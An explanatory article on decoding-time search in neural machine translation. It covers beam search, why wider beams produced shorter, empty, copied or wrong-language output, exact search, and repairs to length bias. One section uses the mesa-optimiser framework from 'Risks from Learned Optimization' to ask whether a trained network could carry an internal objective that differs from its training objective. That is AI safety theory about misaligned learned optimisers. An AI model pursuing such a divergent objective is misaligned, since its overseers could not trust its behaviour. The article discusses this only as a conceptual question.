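# Decoding-time search in machine translation, and which part of the system is optimising

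## What the network does and what the decoder does

Neural machine translation is the automatic translation of text by a neural network that has learned from human translations. A working system has a translation model, which is the network, and a decoder, which is an ordinary computer program wrapped around it. The translation model takes in the source sentence together with the part of the translation that already exists, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. That is all it outputs. The decoder calls the network over and over and turns those probabilities into one finished text. (Engineers also use "decoder" for one half of the network itself, which is a different thing.)

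We naturally describe the whole system as trying to find a good translation, but whether any part of it can be said to try depends on how the network and the decoder divide the work.

### From tokens to sentences

Write x for the source sentence and y for a translation made of the tokens y₁ to y_T. The network's next-token probabilities fix a probability for the whole translation by multiplication:

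$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position t. The last token is always a special end-of-sentence symbol. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le required this symbol in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), one of the papers that established the approach, so that the model would spread its probability over strings of every possible length.

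In an example with invented numbers, a network translating the French sentence "Il pleut" gives "It" a probability of 0.8 as the first word, then 0.5 to "is" after "It", 0.9 to "raining" after "It is", and 0.9 to the end symbol. The translation "It is raining" therefore has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.32. The network also assigns probabilities to other outputs, including "It rains" and nonsense such as "It banana".

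The training data are pairs of source sentences and human translations. Sutskever et al. used 12 million English–French pairs and adjusted the network's parameters to raise the average log probability of the human translation. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, so the training objective has a separate term for each token. At each position the network receives the source and the human translator's earlier words, and its penalty is the negative log of the probability it assigned to the translator's next word. A probability of 0.5 for "is" gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 would give 0.11. Gradient descent, the standard learning algorithm, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty.

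During training, the network never writes a translation of its own, and whole translations are never compared. If the human wrote "raining" and the network put half its probability on "pouring", training penalises it for that half, however good "It is pouring" may be. *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization* (2016) noted the mismatch between training these networks to predict the next word and generating text from them with a separate search procedure that was not used in training.

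In 2014 that was all of training. Current systems often add a stage that doesn't fit this description. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes models trained first on parallel text in the ordinary way and then with reinforcement learning, in which the network generates complete translations and automatic scorers reward or penalise them. The rewards are normalised across each batch, so whether a translation counts as good or bad depends partly on the others in the batch. Whole translations do compete in that second stage, though only during training.

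### Why something has to choose

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰ strings of exactly 20 tokens, which is about 2²⁹⁹, or 10⁹⁰. The 80,000-word output vocabulary of the 2014 system allows about 2³²⁶. The model assigns a probability to every string, though nearly all are gibberish, and a further procedure has to choose which one the user gets.

The most probable string is an obvious choice of output, but it is hard to find. In the older phrase-based systems, a word's score depended on only a few neighbouring words, so a program could merge partial translations that ended the same way instead of exploring each one separately. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, point out that this shortcut fails for most neural models because every probability depends on everything written so far. They also cite a proof that finding the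 most probable string is NP-hard for recurrent networks, the type in use in 2014, which means that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time.

The simplest way out is greedy decoding. At each step the decoder takes the single most probable next token, adds it to the text, and calls the network again:

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{w} \; p(w \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x)$$

Greedy decoding needs about 20 calls to the network for a 20-token translation, but it can't go back and change a token. Suppose the best opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, while the runner-up has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding produces the string with probability 0.30 and misses the one with probability 0.36. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) describe the possibilities as a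 tree with one branch for every next word. Greedy decoding follows a single path through the tree, while beam search, the subject of the next section, keeps several paths open.

In sampling, the decoder draws each next token at random in proportion to its probability, so it produces a complete string y with probability p(y | x). Two runs will usually return different translations. Most implementations have a setting called temperature, which flattens the probabilities when it is above 1 and sharpens them when it is below. In *Quit While You're Ahead*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 512 candidate translations per sentence at a temperature of 1.2, which makes the candidates more varied.

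Greedy decoding and sampling can produce different texts from the same network with the same parameters. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024), a survey of such procedures, therefore distinguishes the language model from the generator, a function that takes an input, a model and some settings and produces its own distribution over outputs. In these terms, users see text from the generator's distribution, which may differ greatly from the model's.

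### Who proposes, who scores, who selects

The work of choosing can be divided into four jobs: proposing candidates, scoring them, comparing the scores to make a selection, and the human job of deciding what the score should reward.

In greedy decoding, the candidates at each step are the tokens of the vocabulary. The network scores them, and a one-line instruction in the decoder compares the scores and keeps the highest-scoring token. The system's designers chose to look for high probability, and the training data determined which tokens have it. In plain sampling, a random number generator selects a token using the same scores, without comparing them.

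Systems that rerank pull the jobs further apart. Chen and his co-authors describe reranking as two stages. The network first generates a set C of candidates for the source sentence s, and a separate scorer r then picks among them:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in C} \; r(h; s, C)$$

The model's own probability need not appear in r. Chen and colleagues report that nearly all the top systems in recent translation contests at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, have used some form of reranking, either when translating or when building their training data.

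The University of Amsterdam's 2026 entry, described in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), shows how far the network and the decoder can be separated. Two commercial large language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each wrote a fresh translation of every source text and then seven more, each an attempt to improve on the one before. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the candidates two at a time and returned a winner or a tie. It judged each pair in both orders, because such judges tend to favour the text in a particular position. A short program added up wins and losses and returned the candidate with the best total. The judging took 142 calls per source text.

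The criterion in this system is written in English. The researchers prompted the judge to pick the translation that was "more accurate and more natural in the target language". One network, Gemini 3.5 Flash, served as both a proposer and the scorer, and a vote count determined the final selection. It is therefore unclear what "the model" was optimising unless one specifies which of the network's two uses is meant and whether the vote count is part of the model.

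The origin of the objective can be just as complicated. Welleck et al. start from what a user would find acceptable, which is usually impossible to measure. A reward function stands in for that, and the scoring function that a program computes often stands in for the reward function. A decoder may maximise the scoring function very well and still return something the user doesn't want.

### Scores for translations

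BLEU, the metric behind most of the older results, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) is a neural network that takes the source, the translation and the reference and predicts the score that human raters would give. Quality estimation (QE) metrics make the same kind of prediction from the source and the translation alone, so a decoder can use them on a sentence that no human has translated.

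Greedy decoding scored respectably on BLEU from the start. Sutskever and his co-authors used it with an ensemble of five networks and got 33.00 BLEU on English–French, against 33.30 for a phrase-based system.

None of these metrics is now the best available substitute for human judgement. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces results from WMT's 2026 comparison of automatic scores with human ratings, on a scale where 1 would be perfect agreement. COMET-22, a widely used version of COMET, scored 0.736, a variant of BLEU 0.725, and the QE metric COMETKiwi-22 0.575. Large language models prompted to act as judges scored about 0.83. The older metrics still matter because much of the research on decoding used them as objectives, evaluation measures, or both.

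### What counts as an optimiser

In ordinary use, an optimiser is a process that compares alternatives by some objective and keeps those that score higher. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) more strictly defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies or the like) for elements that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. This definition has shaped much of the later discussion in AI safety.

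Under this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on how it works internally, not on how good its results are. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search. The designer searched among possible shapes for the cap. Any object's behaviour can be described as if it maximised something, though for a bottle cap that might just be behaving like a bottle cap. So a translation system's high COMET scores do not show that it contains a search for high COMET scores.

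The definition's proposers acknowledge in the same paper that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", and Hubinger, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), called theirs "very mechanistic" and mentioned competing definitions. But it works well enough for simple cases. A greedy decoder does search, because at every step its code compares the tokens in the vocabulary to find the most probable one. The search is short-sighted, since it doesn't compare whole translations, and its only measure of quality is the model's probability. A decoder that samples once doesn't search.

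Optimisation could happen in three places in a translation system. During training, gradient descent searches for network parameters that make the human translations more probable. At run time, the decoder may search through strings. The network might also run its own search while it computes next-token probabilities, for example by working out several continuations of the sentence and favouring the token that leads to the best one.

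Hubinger and colleagues coined the word mesa-optimiser for that last possibility. The training algorithm is the base optimiser, and its criterion is the base objective. If it produces a network that is itself an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion its internal search uses is the mesa-objective. The two objectives can differ because training selects networks by their outputs, not by the criterion behind those outputs. The word mesa-optimiser describes the algorithm that the network as a whole carries out, not a separate agent inside it.

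Anyone can check the first two places by reading the source code. Checking the third requires evidence about what happens inside the network, and next-token training neither requires an internal search nor rules one out.

The 2019 paper does offer an argument about when to expect one. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Let P be the bits that training can supply, N the number of different situations the network must handle, x the bits of search that the network performs for itself at run time, and f(x) what it costs training to build a network that can do this. If every situation needs its own separate solution, training has to spread its remaining effort over all N of them, and the total available for each is

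$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As N grows, the first term shrinks and x dominates, which favours networks that search. Hubinger and his co-authors call this a toy model, and its main assumption looks wrong for translation. Almost every sentence is new, but sentences share their grammar and most of their words, so what training supplies for one carries over to many others. The paper also suggests that "hard-coded optimization", where programmers write the search and the network supplies only the objective, reduces the benefit of further search inside the network. A translation model paired with a decoder that searches for probable strings closely fits that description.

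Bits also give a rough measure of how much training and decoding each contribute. Picking one string out of 2²⁹⁹ takes 299 bits. Suppose the trained model gives the desired translation a probability of one in a thousand. Sampling will then produce it about once in 2¹⁰ attempts, so training has supplied about 289 bits and the decoder must supply the other 10 or so. Those 10 bits can still determine whether the translation is good or bad.

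However, counting bits doesn't show where in the system a goal resides. The network may rule out nearly all of the possible translations without ever comparing two of them, while a few lines of decoder code compare the candidates by a standard that somebody else chose. When such a system consistently produces whatever scores highest, it is still unclear whether that goal-like behaviour belongs to the network, to the decoder, or only to the two working together.

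## Beam search, and why wider beams made translations worse

Beam search works like greedy decoding, except that it extends k partial translations side by side instead of one, where k is the beam width. Nearly every neural translation system of the 2010s used it. It looks for the translation to which the network assigns the highest probability, and widening the beam makes that search more thorough without changing the network or the objective. From about 2017, researchers reported that wider beams made translations worse, although one would expect a more thorough search to improve them or, at worst, to use more computation to find the same ones.

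### How beam search works

The decoder starts with an empty text and repeats five steps. It adds log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities, which gives the same ranking.

1. It sends each partial translation to the network and appends every token in the vocabulary to it. With a beam of 5 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that makes 160,000 candidates.
2. It scores each candidate by adding the log probability of the new token to the score of the text before it.
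3. It ranks all the candidates together. Those in the top k that end with the end-of-sentence symbol go onto a separate list of finished translations.
4. It keeps the k best unfinished candidates and discards the others for good.
5. If the finished list holds k translations, or the texts have reached a length limit, it stops and returns the finished translation with the highest score. Otherwise it goes back to the first step.

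Software packages differ in how they treat finished translations and in when they stop, and some of these differences affect quality.

A beam of 2 is enough to avoid the mistake that greedy decoding made in the earlier two-token example. Suppose the opening tokens are A, with probability 0.6, and B, with probability 0.4. After A, the network now gives three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. After B, it gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Every text ends after the second token. Greedy decoding chooses A and returns a string with probability 0.24. The beam of 2 keeps both A and B, compares all five two-token strings, and returns the one with probability 0.36.

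Greedy decoding has made a search error here, meaning it failed to return the output that scores highest on its own objective. Beam search makes search errors too. If B had been only the third most probable opening, a beam of 2 would have discarded it before reaching the 0.9.

### The beam search curse

In older phrase-based systems, wider beams usually improved both the model scores and the translations, though with diminishing returns, and beams of 100 to 500 were normal. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested whether this held for neural systems. They ran the University of Edinburgh's WMT 2016 systems, which covered eight language pairs, with different beam widths and measured BLEU.

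In almost every language pair, BLEU rose to a peak and then fell as the beam widened. When the decoder ranked translations by their raw log probability, the best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. When Koehn and Knowles divided each score by the length of the translation, the best BLEU rose in five of the eight pairs and the peak moved to between 30 and 50 in almost all of them, but quality still dropped beyond the peak. They attributed the drop mainly to shorter output.

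Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) named the problem in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* and put the limit much lower, at about 5. In their own Chinese–English system, a small recurrent network trained on two million sentence pairs, BLEU fell once the beam was wider than 3.

Most of the gap between beam widths of 5 and 30–50 arises because the two groups used different scores. The decline after 3 occurred with raw log probabilities, and Koehn and Knowles also found a peak as low as 4 on raw scores. When Yang and colleagues divided by length, their BLEU on development data was 37.7 with beams of about 15 and 38.2 with beams of about 40, so that system had not peaked at 5 either. The remaining spread on raw scores, from 3 to about 30, may come from differences in languages, networks and training data, whose effects neither paper separates.

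Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, confirmed that wider beams find translations that are more probable under the model, even as BLEU falls. The problem therefore lies in the decoder's objective rather than its search. Researchers call it model error when the output that scores highest under the model is not a good translation.

### Why ending early pays

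Each further token multiplies a translation's probability by a number no greater than 1, so longer translations tend to have lower probabilities. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens, including the end symbol, and the network gives each a probability of 0.8. The whole translation then has probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115. If the network also gives the end symbol a probability of 0.02 as the first token, the empty translation scores nearly twice as high as the good one.

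A narrow beam never finds the empty translation. Suppose six other opening tokens each have a probability of 0.03, so that the end symbol ranks eighth. A beam of 5 discards the end symbol at the first step and produces the good translation. A beam of 8 keeps it and adds the empty translation to the finished list. The good translation stays more probable than the empty one for 17 tokens, but its probability drops to 0.018 at the 18th, so the system returns the empty translation.

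Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, show the same thing in a real system. The correct translation was "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing". The empty translation ranked 622nd at the first step, far outside any ordinary beam, but by the third step the correct translation scored lower than the empty one.

With raw scores, the BLEU of their Russian–English system fell from 24.9 at a beam of 10 to 22.5 at 150 and 3.7 at 1,000. At the widest setting, the output contained less than a third as many words as the reference translations, and 37.3% of the translations were empty. Even then, sentences of ten words or fewer lost less than 2 BLEU points. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since with ten tokens at 0.8 the good translation has a probability of 0.107, well above the 0.02.

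Some of the collapse reflects how BLEU works. If the output is shorter than the reference, BLEU multiplies the score by a brevity penalty,

$$bp = e^{\,1 - 1/r}$$

where r is the ratio of the output's length to the reference's. At a ratio of 0.31 the penalty leaves only about 11% of the score. But METEOR, another word-matching metric, also fell from 30.9 to 12.8, and a translation with two thirds of its words missing has lost content whichever metric one uses.

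Yang and his co-authors attribute the shorter translations to two effects. With a wider beam, the decoder finds the end symbol earlier, so the list of finished candidates fills up with shorter ones. The decoder then picks the highest-scoring candidate from that list, which again favours the shortest.

Murray and Chiang trace the preference to label bias, a known weakness of models that assign probabilities one token at a time. The probabilities of all possible continuations of an opening must add up to 1, so later tokens cannot reduce the probability that the network has already assigned to that opening.

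Their illustration is a toy system that translates the French "un hélicoptère" word by word, so it must choose between "a" and "an" before it has seen the noun. In the tree from earlier in this section, A is "a", with the probability after it shared among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", and B is "an", where nearly all of the probability goes to "autogyro". The beam of 2 finds the more probable string, "an autogyro", while greedy decoding makes its search error and returns "a helicopter". The end symbol is the extreme case, because nothing can follow it and a text that reaches it loses no more probability.

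Real translation networks read the whole source sentence before producing any output, so the effect should be weaker in them, and strongest where the network has learned least. The evidence for the second prediction is mixed. Murray and Chiang retrained their Russian–English system on half and on a tenth of the data and concluded that systems with less data suffer more. But when the beam was widened from 10 to 150, the systems using raw scores lost 2.4 BLEU points with all the data, 3.6 with half and 1.9 with a tenth.

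### Copies and wrong languages

Wide beams can also produce copies of the source sentence, as well as translations that are too short. Ott et al. found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the pairs in the public English–French and English–German training sets, the "translation" was mostly a copy of the source, because the text had been collected automatically from the web. A network trained on such data gives some probability to copying. In the English–French system, copies made up 2.6% of the output with greedy decoding, 2.9% with a beam of 5, 3.2% with a beam of 10 and 3.5% with a beam of 20.

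The copy gets into the beam much as the empty translation does. Its first token is about as improbable as copies are in the training data. After about three copied tokens, though, the network gives each further one a probability close to 1. With invented numbers, if the first token of a 20-token copy has a probability of 0.02 and each later token has 0.99, the whole copy has a probability of 0.0165, again above the 0.0115 of the good translation. The search finds this copy only if the beam is wide enough to keep the unlikely first token.

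To test the explanation, Ott and colleagues trained English–German networks on a small news commentary dataset with no copies, and then on versions in which they replaced some of the human translations with the source sentence. On the untouched data, BLEU improved as the beam widened across the range they tried. Replacing just 1% of the translations lowered BLEU by 3.3 points at a beam of 20, and replacing 10% cut it by more than half at every beam wider than 1.

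Yang, Huang and Ma were not persuaded by the copying explanation, because copied sentences appear only in data for European languages and their own system translated from Chinese. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the set-ups differed. Ott's decoder ranked translations by length-normalised scores, which removes much of the bias towards short output and makes the effect of copying easier to see, while Yang's decoder used raw scores on data without copies.

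The copying result also raises doubts about whether to search for the most probable text at all. Ott and his co-authors point out that even a network that matched its training data perfectly might rank the copy first. If a sentence has a hundred equally likely translations, each has a probability of at most 1%, so a copy with a probability of 2% would rank above all of them.

In networks that translate between many languages, widening the beam can also make output in the wrong language more common. Yang, Lee and Tadepalli (2024), in *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested a network for English and ten other languages on pairs for which it had seen no direct training examples. For German–French, the output was in the wrong language in 23.1% of sentences with a beam of 5, 31.7% with 10 and 41.4% with 20, while BLEU fell from 17.3 to 14.3. Averaged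 over twelve directions, the rate rose from 22.9% with a beam of 5 to 31.3% with 20, but in the two directions into Romanian it stayed near 2% at both widths.

Nearly all of the wrong-language output was either English or a copy of the source. In one French–German example traced step by step, the first token of an English candidate had a low log probability of −3.58, but later tokens lowered the candidate's score very little. The beam of 5 dropped it. In the beam of 20, it fell out of the top five at the fourth step but stayed in the beam, ranked first by the seventh step, and finished with a higher score than the German translation that the narrower beam had returned.

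### Repairs to the search and repairs to the objective

Write s for a translation's summed log probability and L for its number of tokens. The main repairs are these:

| Repair | Score or rule | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | s / L | Objective |
| Google's 2016 correction | s × 6^α / (5 + L)^α | Objective |
| Length reward | s + γL | Objective |
| Language check | s + α × log probability that the text is in the right language | Objective |
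| Later stopping | Continue until no unfinished text can overtake the best finished one | Search |
| Copy filter | Reject finished texts that overlap with the source by half or more | Permitted outputs |
| Data cleaning | Remove suspect pairs before training | Network |

In the 20-token example, the good translation has a summed log probability of −4.46 and the empty one −3.91. Dividing by length changes these scores to −0.22 and −3.91, so the good translation scores higher. With a length reward, it scores higher when γ exceeds 0.029.

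Murray and Chiang argue that these corrections change the model because they alter which translation counts as best, not how the program looks for it, though engineers often describe them as adjustments to beam search. The network's parameters and the loop of expanding, scoring and pruning stay the same. But the loop no longer compares translations by the probability that the network assigned, so even one extra term in the decoder's code gives the system a different objective.

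Murray and Chiang set the length reward's γ by translating a small set of sentences, raising γ if the output was shorter than the human translations and lowering it if the output was longer. On Russian–English, this raised BLEU at a beam of 1,000 from 3.7 to 25.7, while plain length normalisation raised it to 25.3. Both scores are about one point below the best results at narrower widths, so very wide beams still did slight harm. The learned γ also fell from 0.716 at a width of 10 to 0.562 at 1,000, which means the objective that worked best depended partly on how widely the decoder searched.

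A large reward can push the other way. Adding a token changes the score by its log probability plus γ, so with γ at 0.6 any token with a probability above 0.55 raises the score, whether or not the translation needs it. One answer is to stop paying the reward beyond an expected length. Yang, Huang and Ma had a small additional network predict that length from the source sentence. They also used the prediction in a score modelled on BLEU:

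$$\text{score}(y) = \log bp + \frac{s}{L}$$

Here bp is the brevity penalty given above, with the predicted length in place of the reference length, so part of the decoder's objective now came from a second trained network. With this score and beams of about 40, their system reached 36.2 BLEU on test data, compared with 32.9 for the default decoder with a beam of 5. Quality on development data kept rising as the beam widened.

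Stopping rules change only the search. With raw scores, the decoder can safely stop once a finished translation ranks first, because adding tokens can only lower the scores of the unfinished ones. This isn't safe with length-normalised scores, because a text with a poor opening can raise its average as it gets longer. Yang, Huang and Ma therefore divide the best unfinished text's summed log probability by the maximum permitted length. The sum can only fall, so the result is an upper limit on the text's final average, and the decoder stops once the best finished translation reaches or exceeds that limit. This gained about 0.9 BLEU points over ordinary length normalisation. The extra searching helped because the decoder was no longer maximising raw probability.

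The length corrections don't prevent copies, because a copy is about as long as a good translation and dividing both scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Ott and his co-authors instead filtered the training data and rejected copies during decoding, which together gained 0.5 BLEU over the original system. To reduce wrong-language output, Yang, Lee and Tadepalli added the score of a separate language-identification program to the ranking at every step. This cut the average rate of such output from 22.9% to 7.7% without further training the translation network.

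### Beam search in current systems

Few users today would encounter the curse, because few systems use wide beams. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), widths of 2 to 5 are usually enough, and sampling has become more common for open-ended text. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes beam search as still suited to tasks such as translation, where output length is fairly predictable.

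A beam can also be too narrow. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) describes a translator for a variety of Nawatl, an indigenous language of Mexico, that sometimes stopped in the middle of a word when the input was very short. Widening the beam from 4 to 8 removed these truncations from the test set, because the complete words stayed in the beam long enough for their scores to overtake those of the fragments. The wider beam therefore produced longer output, although wider beams usually produce shorter output. The paper attributes the fault to a combination of the network's probabilities, the way the software splits words into tokens, the length correction and the stopping rule.

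It is less clear whether wide beams harm translation when the model is a large language model. *Salute the Classic* (2024) revisited Koehn and Knowles's six challenges with Llama 2 models trained to translate German into English, and concluded that the beam search problem "may not apply to LLMs". A beam of 5 scored higher than sampling, by 41.6 to 39.2 on BLEU and 83.9 to 83.5 on COMET, but the experiment didn't vary the beam width, so it can't settle whether wider beams do harm.

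In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on NLLB-200, a network built only for translation, and Tower+ 9B, a language model adapted for it. When they translated from English into 124 languages with NLLB-200, about half of the languages benefited from a beam of 7. They left out beams wider than 7 because earlier studies had found that wide beams made translations worse, so their results don't show whether this is still true.

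Even at small beam widths, gains in probability did not closely match gains in translation quality. For NLLB-200, a handful of facts about the languages, such as word order and the amount of text available online, accounted for about half of the variation in how much a beam of 7 raised the output's probability, but less than a tenth of the variation in how much it improved the translation.

Outside translation, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran beam search with three language models of about seven billion parameters on questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. Each unit in their search was a whole reasoning step rather than a token. When the search ranked steps by the model's own confidence, widening the beam from 1 to 4 left one model's score unchanged and lowered the other two by 5.4 and 3.9 percentage points. When it ranked them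 using a separate network trained to judge reasoning steps, the wider beam raised all three scores, by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

Their explanation is that picking the highest of many noisy scores favours candidates whose scores happen to be too high. If Δ is the true difference in quality between the correct candidate and the wrong ones, and σ is the size of the scorer's random errors, search should help up to a pool of about

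$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

candidates. When Δ equals σ, that is fewer than three. When Δ is 2.33 times σ it is about 16, which is what a beam of 4 produces in their set-up, because each of the four paths generates four continuations.

The formula treats the scorer's errors as random and independent across candidates. But the errors that wide beams exposed in translation were systematic, with the probabilities repeatedly favouring early endings, copies and the wrong language. The amount of noise alone therefore can't determine a safe beam width for a translator.

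## Exact search and the empty translation

Even a beam of 1,000 discards nearly every possible translation, so the wide-beam experiments gave only indirect evidence of what a complete search would return. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a decoder that always finds the most probable output, the mode, and ran it on an entire test set. The mode was the empty translation for 51.8% of the sentences.

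### How a search can be exact

A program can't check 10⁹⁰ strings one by one, but it can rule out most of them without scoring them. Each extra token lowers a translation's probability, so a partial translation is always more probable than any longer one that begins with it. Once the decoder has one finished translation, it can discard every partial translation that is already less probable.

Stahlberg and Byrne's procedure is a depth-first search, which follows one path through the tree of possible texts as far as it can before backing up to try another:

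1. Run ordinary beam search and record the log probability of its output as the bound γ.
2. Starting from an empty text, add one token, trying the end symbol before any other.
3. If the new text scores below γ, discard it and everything that could follow it.
4. If the new text ends with the end symbol and scores above γ, store it as the best so far and raise γ to its score.
5. Otherwise keep extending it. When a text has no untried extensions, go back to the one before it, and stop when nothing remains.

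In the previous section's 20-token example, beam search with a width of 5 finds the good translation, so γ starts at −4.46. The decoder tries the end symbol first and raises γ to −3.91, the score of the empty translation. It then follows the good translation for 17 tokens and drops it at the 18th, where the score falls to −4.02. The six openings with a probability of 0.03 stay in the search only if the next token has a probability of at least two thirds. If no other path stays above γ, the decoder has proved that the empty translation is the mode.

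The amount of computation exact search needs varies a lot from sentence to sentence. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) found in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* that the search finished within 1,000 calls to the network for about half of their translation sentences, while some took 100,000 or more. That is too slow for a product but manageable for an experiment.

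### What the exact decoder returned

Stahlberg and Byrne tested a Transformer, the type of network that had replaced recurrent networks in translation, on the 2,169 sentences of WMT's 2015 English–German test set.

| Decoder | Empty outputs | Search errors | Output length ÷ reference length | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.0% | 73.6% | 1.02 | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 0.0% | 57.7% | 1.00 | 30.3 |
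| Exact | 51.8% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 2.1 |

The beam of 10 made search errors on 57.7% of the sentences, meaning it missed the most probable output. For 51.8% of the sentences, that output was the empty translation, which the beam never returned. It missed a most probable output that contained words in only about 6% of sentences. A beam of 100 took ten times as long and still made search errors on 53.6% of the sentences.

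Longer sentences had empty modes more often, and above 40 tokens almost every mode was empty. The problem occurred across network designs. A recurrent network had empty modes for 47.7% of the sentences and a convolutional one for 41.2%. A larger, carefully tuned Transformer did better, but still had empty modes for 25.8%.

### Two errors that cancel out

Detecting a model error requires judging the quality of a translation, but detecting a search error only requires finding an output with a higher probability than the one returned. The exact decoder revealed large numbers of both. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, notes that one might expect mostly search errors, since these systems combine a powerful model with a very simple search.

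On half of the test set, the two errors occurred together. The model ranked an empty string first, the decoder failed to find it, and the user got a reasonable translation. *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (Borgeaud and Emerson, 2020) describes the errors as partly cancelling out. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors" and found this highly unsatisfactory.

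To see what else was wrong, they then required each translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. This ruled out the empty string, but many outputs were still too short, at between 0.3 and 0.5 of the source sentence's length.

Fixing the length exactly worked much better. On the 48.3% of sentences for which these slower searches finished, exact search limited to the length of the beam's output scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as the beam of 10. With the length of the human reference, which a real system wouldn't know, it scored 37.9. So finding the most probable translation of a given length didn't lower the BLEU score. The network's probabilities were mainly a poor guide for comparing short translations with long ones.

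With length normalisation, extra tokens can raise the score as well as lower it, so Stahlberg and Byrne kept a separate bound for each possible length. Exact search with normalised scores produced translations of about the right length and reached 36.4 BLEU on the same subset, slightly below the 37.0 of unnormalised beam search. Beam search scored only 30.3 on the full test set, so the sentences whose exact searches finished are probably easier than average, and these comparisons may not hold for long sentences.

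### Is the mode worth finding?

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) objected to blaming the model. MAP (maximum a posteriori) decoding means searching for the mode, the model's most probable translation. A translation model spreads its probability over a huge number of strings, and the mode may hold only a tiny share. Its length is then a poor guide to the length of the translations that hold most of the probability.

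*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the general point with repeated two-outcome random draws. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet nearly every actual sequence will have about 80. Borgeaud and Emerson compare the problem to vote splitting in elections. Similar good translations split the probability among themselves, so a string with no similar alternatives can be the most probable output with only a small share.

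Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples per sentence to examine the whole distribution in networks translating between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On the German test sets, the distinct translations among those samples covered an average of 7% to 9% of the total probability. For 46.7% of the English–German sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. The beam search output appeared among the samples for fewer than half of the German test sentences and fewer than a tenth of the Nepali and Sinhala ones.

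Empty translations were also rare. Across the test sets, between 2.8% and 33.3% of sentences had at least one empty translation among their 1,000 samples, and those sentences had about 1.2 each. The samples were also closer than beam search outputs to human translations in length, and usually in word choice and word order. A model whose mode is empty can therefore still have learned roughly how long translations should be.

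Single samples still scored well below beam search on the English–German test set, with a METEOR score of 20.5 compared with 34.9. Using the reference to pick the best of 30 samples raised the score to 35.7, so good translations were usually among them. Eikema and Aziz proposed minimum Bayes risk decoding, the subject of the next section, as a way to choose among samples without a reference.

They called the mode "essentially arbitrary", which seems too strong. An arbitrary choice among probable translations would usually be an ordinary translation, but the mode was the empty string for half of a test set. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on applying trained language models, accepts their view that one should judge a model by its whole distribution, but examines what makes modes bad.

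### Why the end symbol gets too much probability

In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) removed every empty translation from their English–German training data, so training should have pushed the probability of an empty output close to zero. Yet with a beam of 512, their German–English system returned an empty translation for 52.5% of 200 test sentences.

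They blamed part of this on label smoothing, a common training technique that stops networks from becoming overconfident. Training aims for a probability of 0.9 rather than 1 for the human translator's next word, and spreads the other 0.1 over the rest of the vocabulary. This lowers each word's score slightly, and the reductions add up over a sentence. Without smoothing, the average log probability per token of the reference was −0.40, so a 20-word translation scored about −8.0, higher than the empty translation's −8.94. With smoothing, the average was −0.51, and the same translation scored −10.2, lower than the empty translation's −9.41.

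Switching off label smoothing only reduced the share of empty outputs to 43.0%, so label smoothing can't be the main cause. But it does affect wide beams. In *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, Liang, Wang and Cao (2022) corrected the probabilities at decoding time and gained up to 0.3 BLEU with a beam of 4 and up to 2.8 with a beam of 200.

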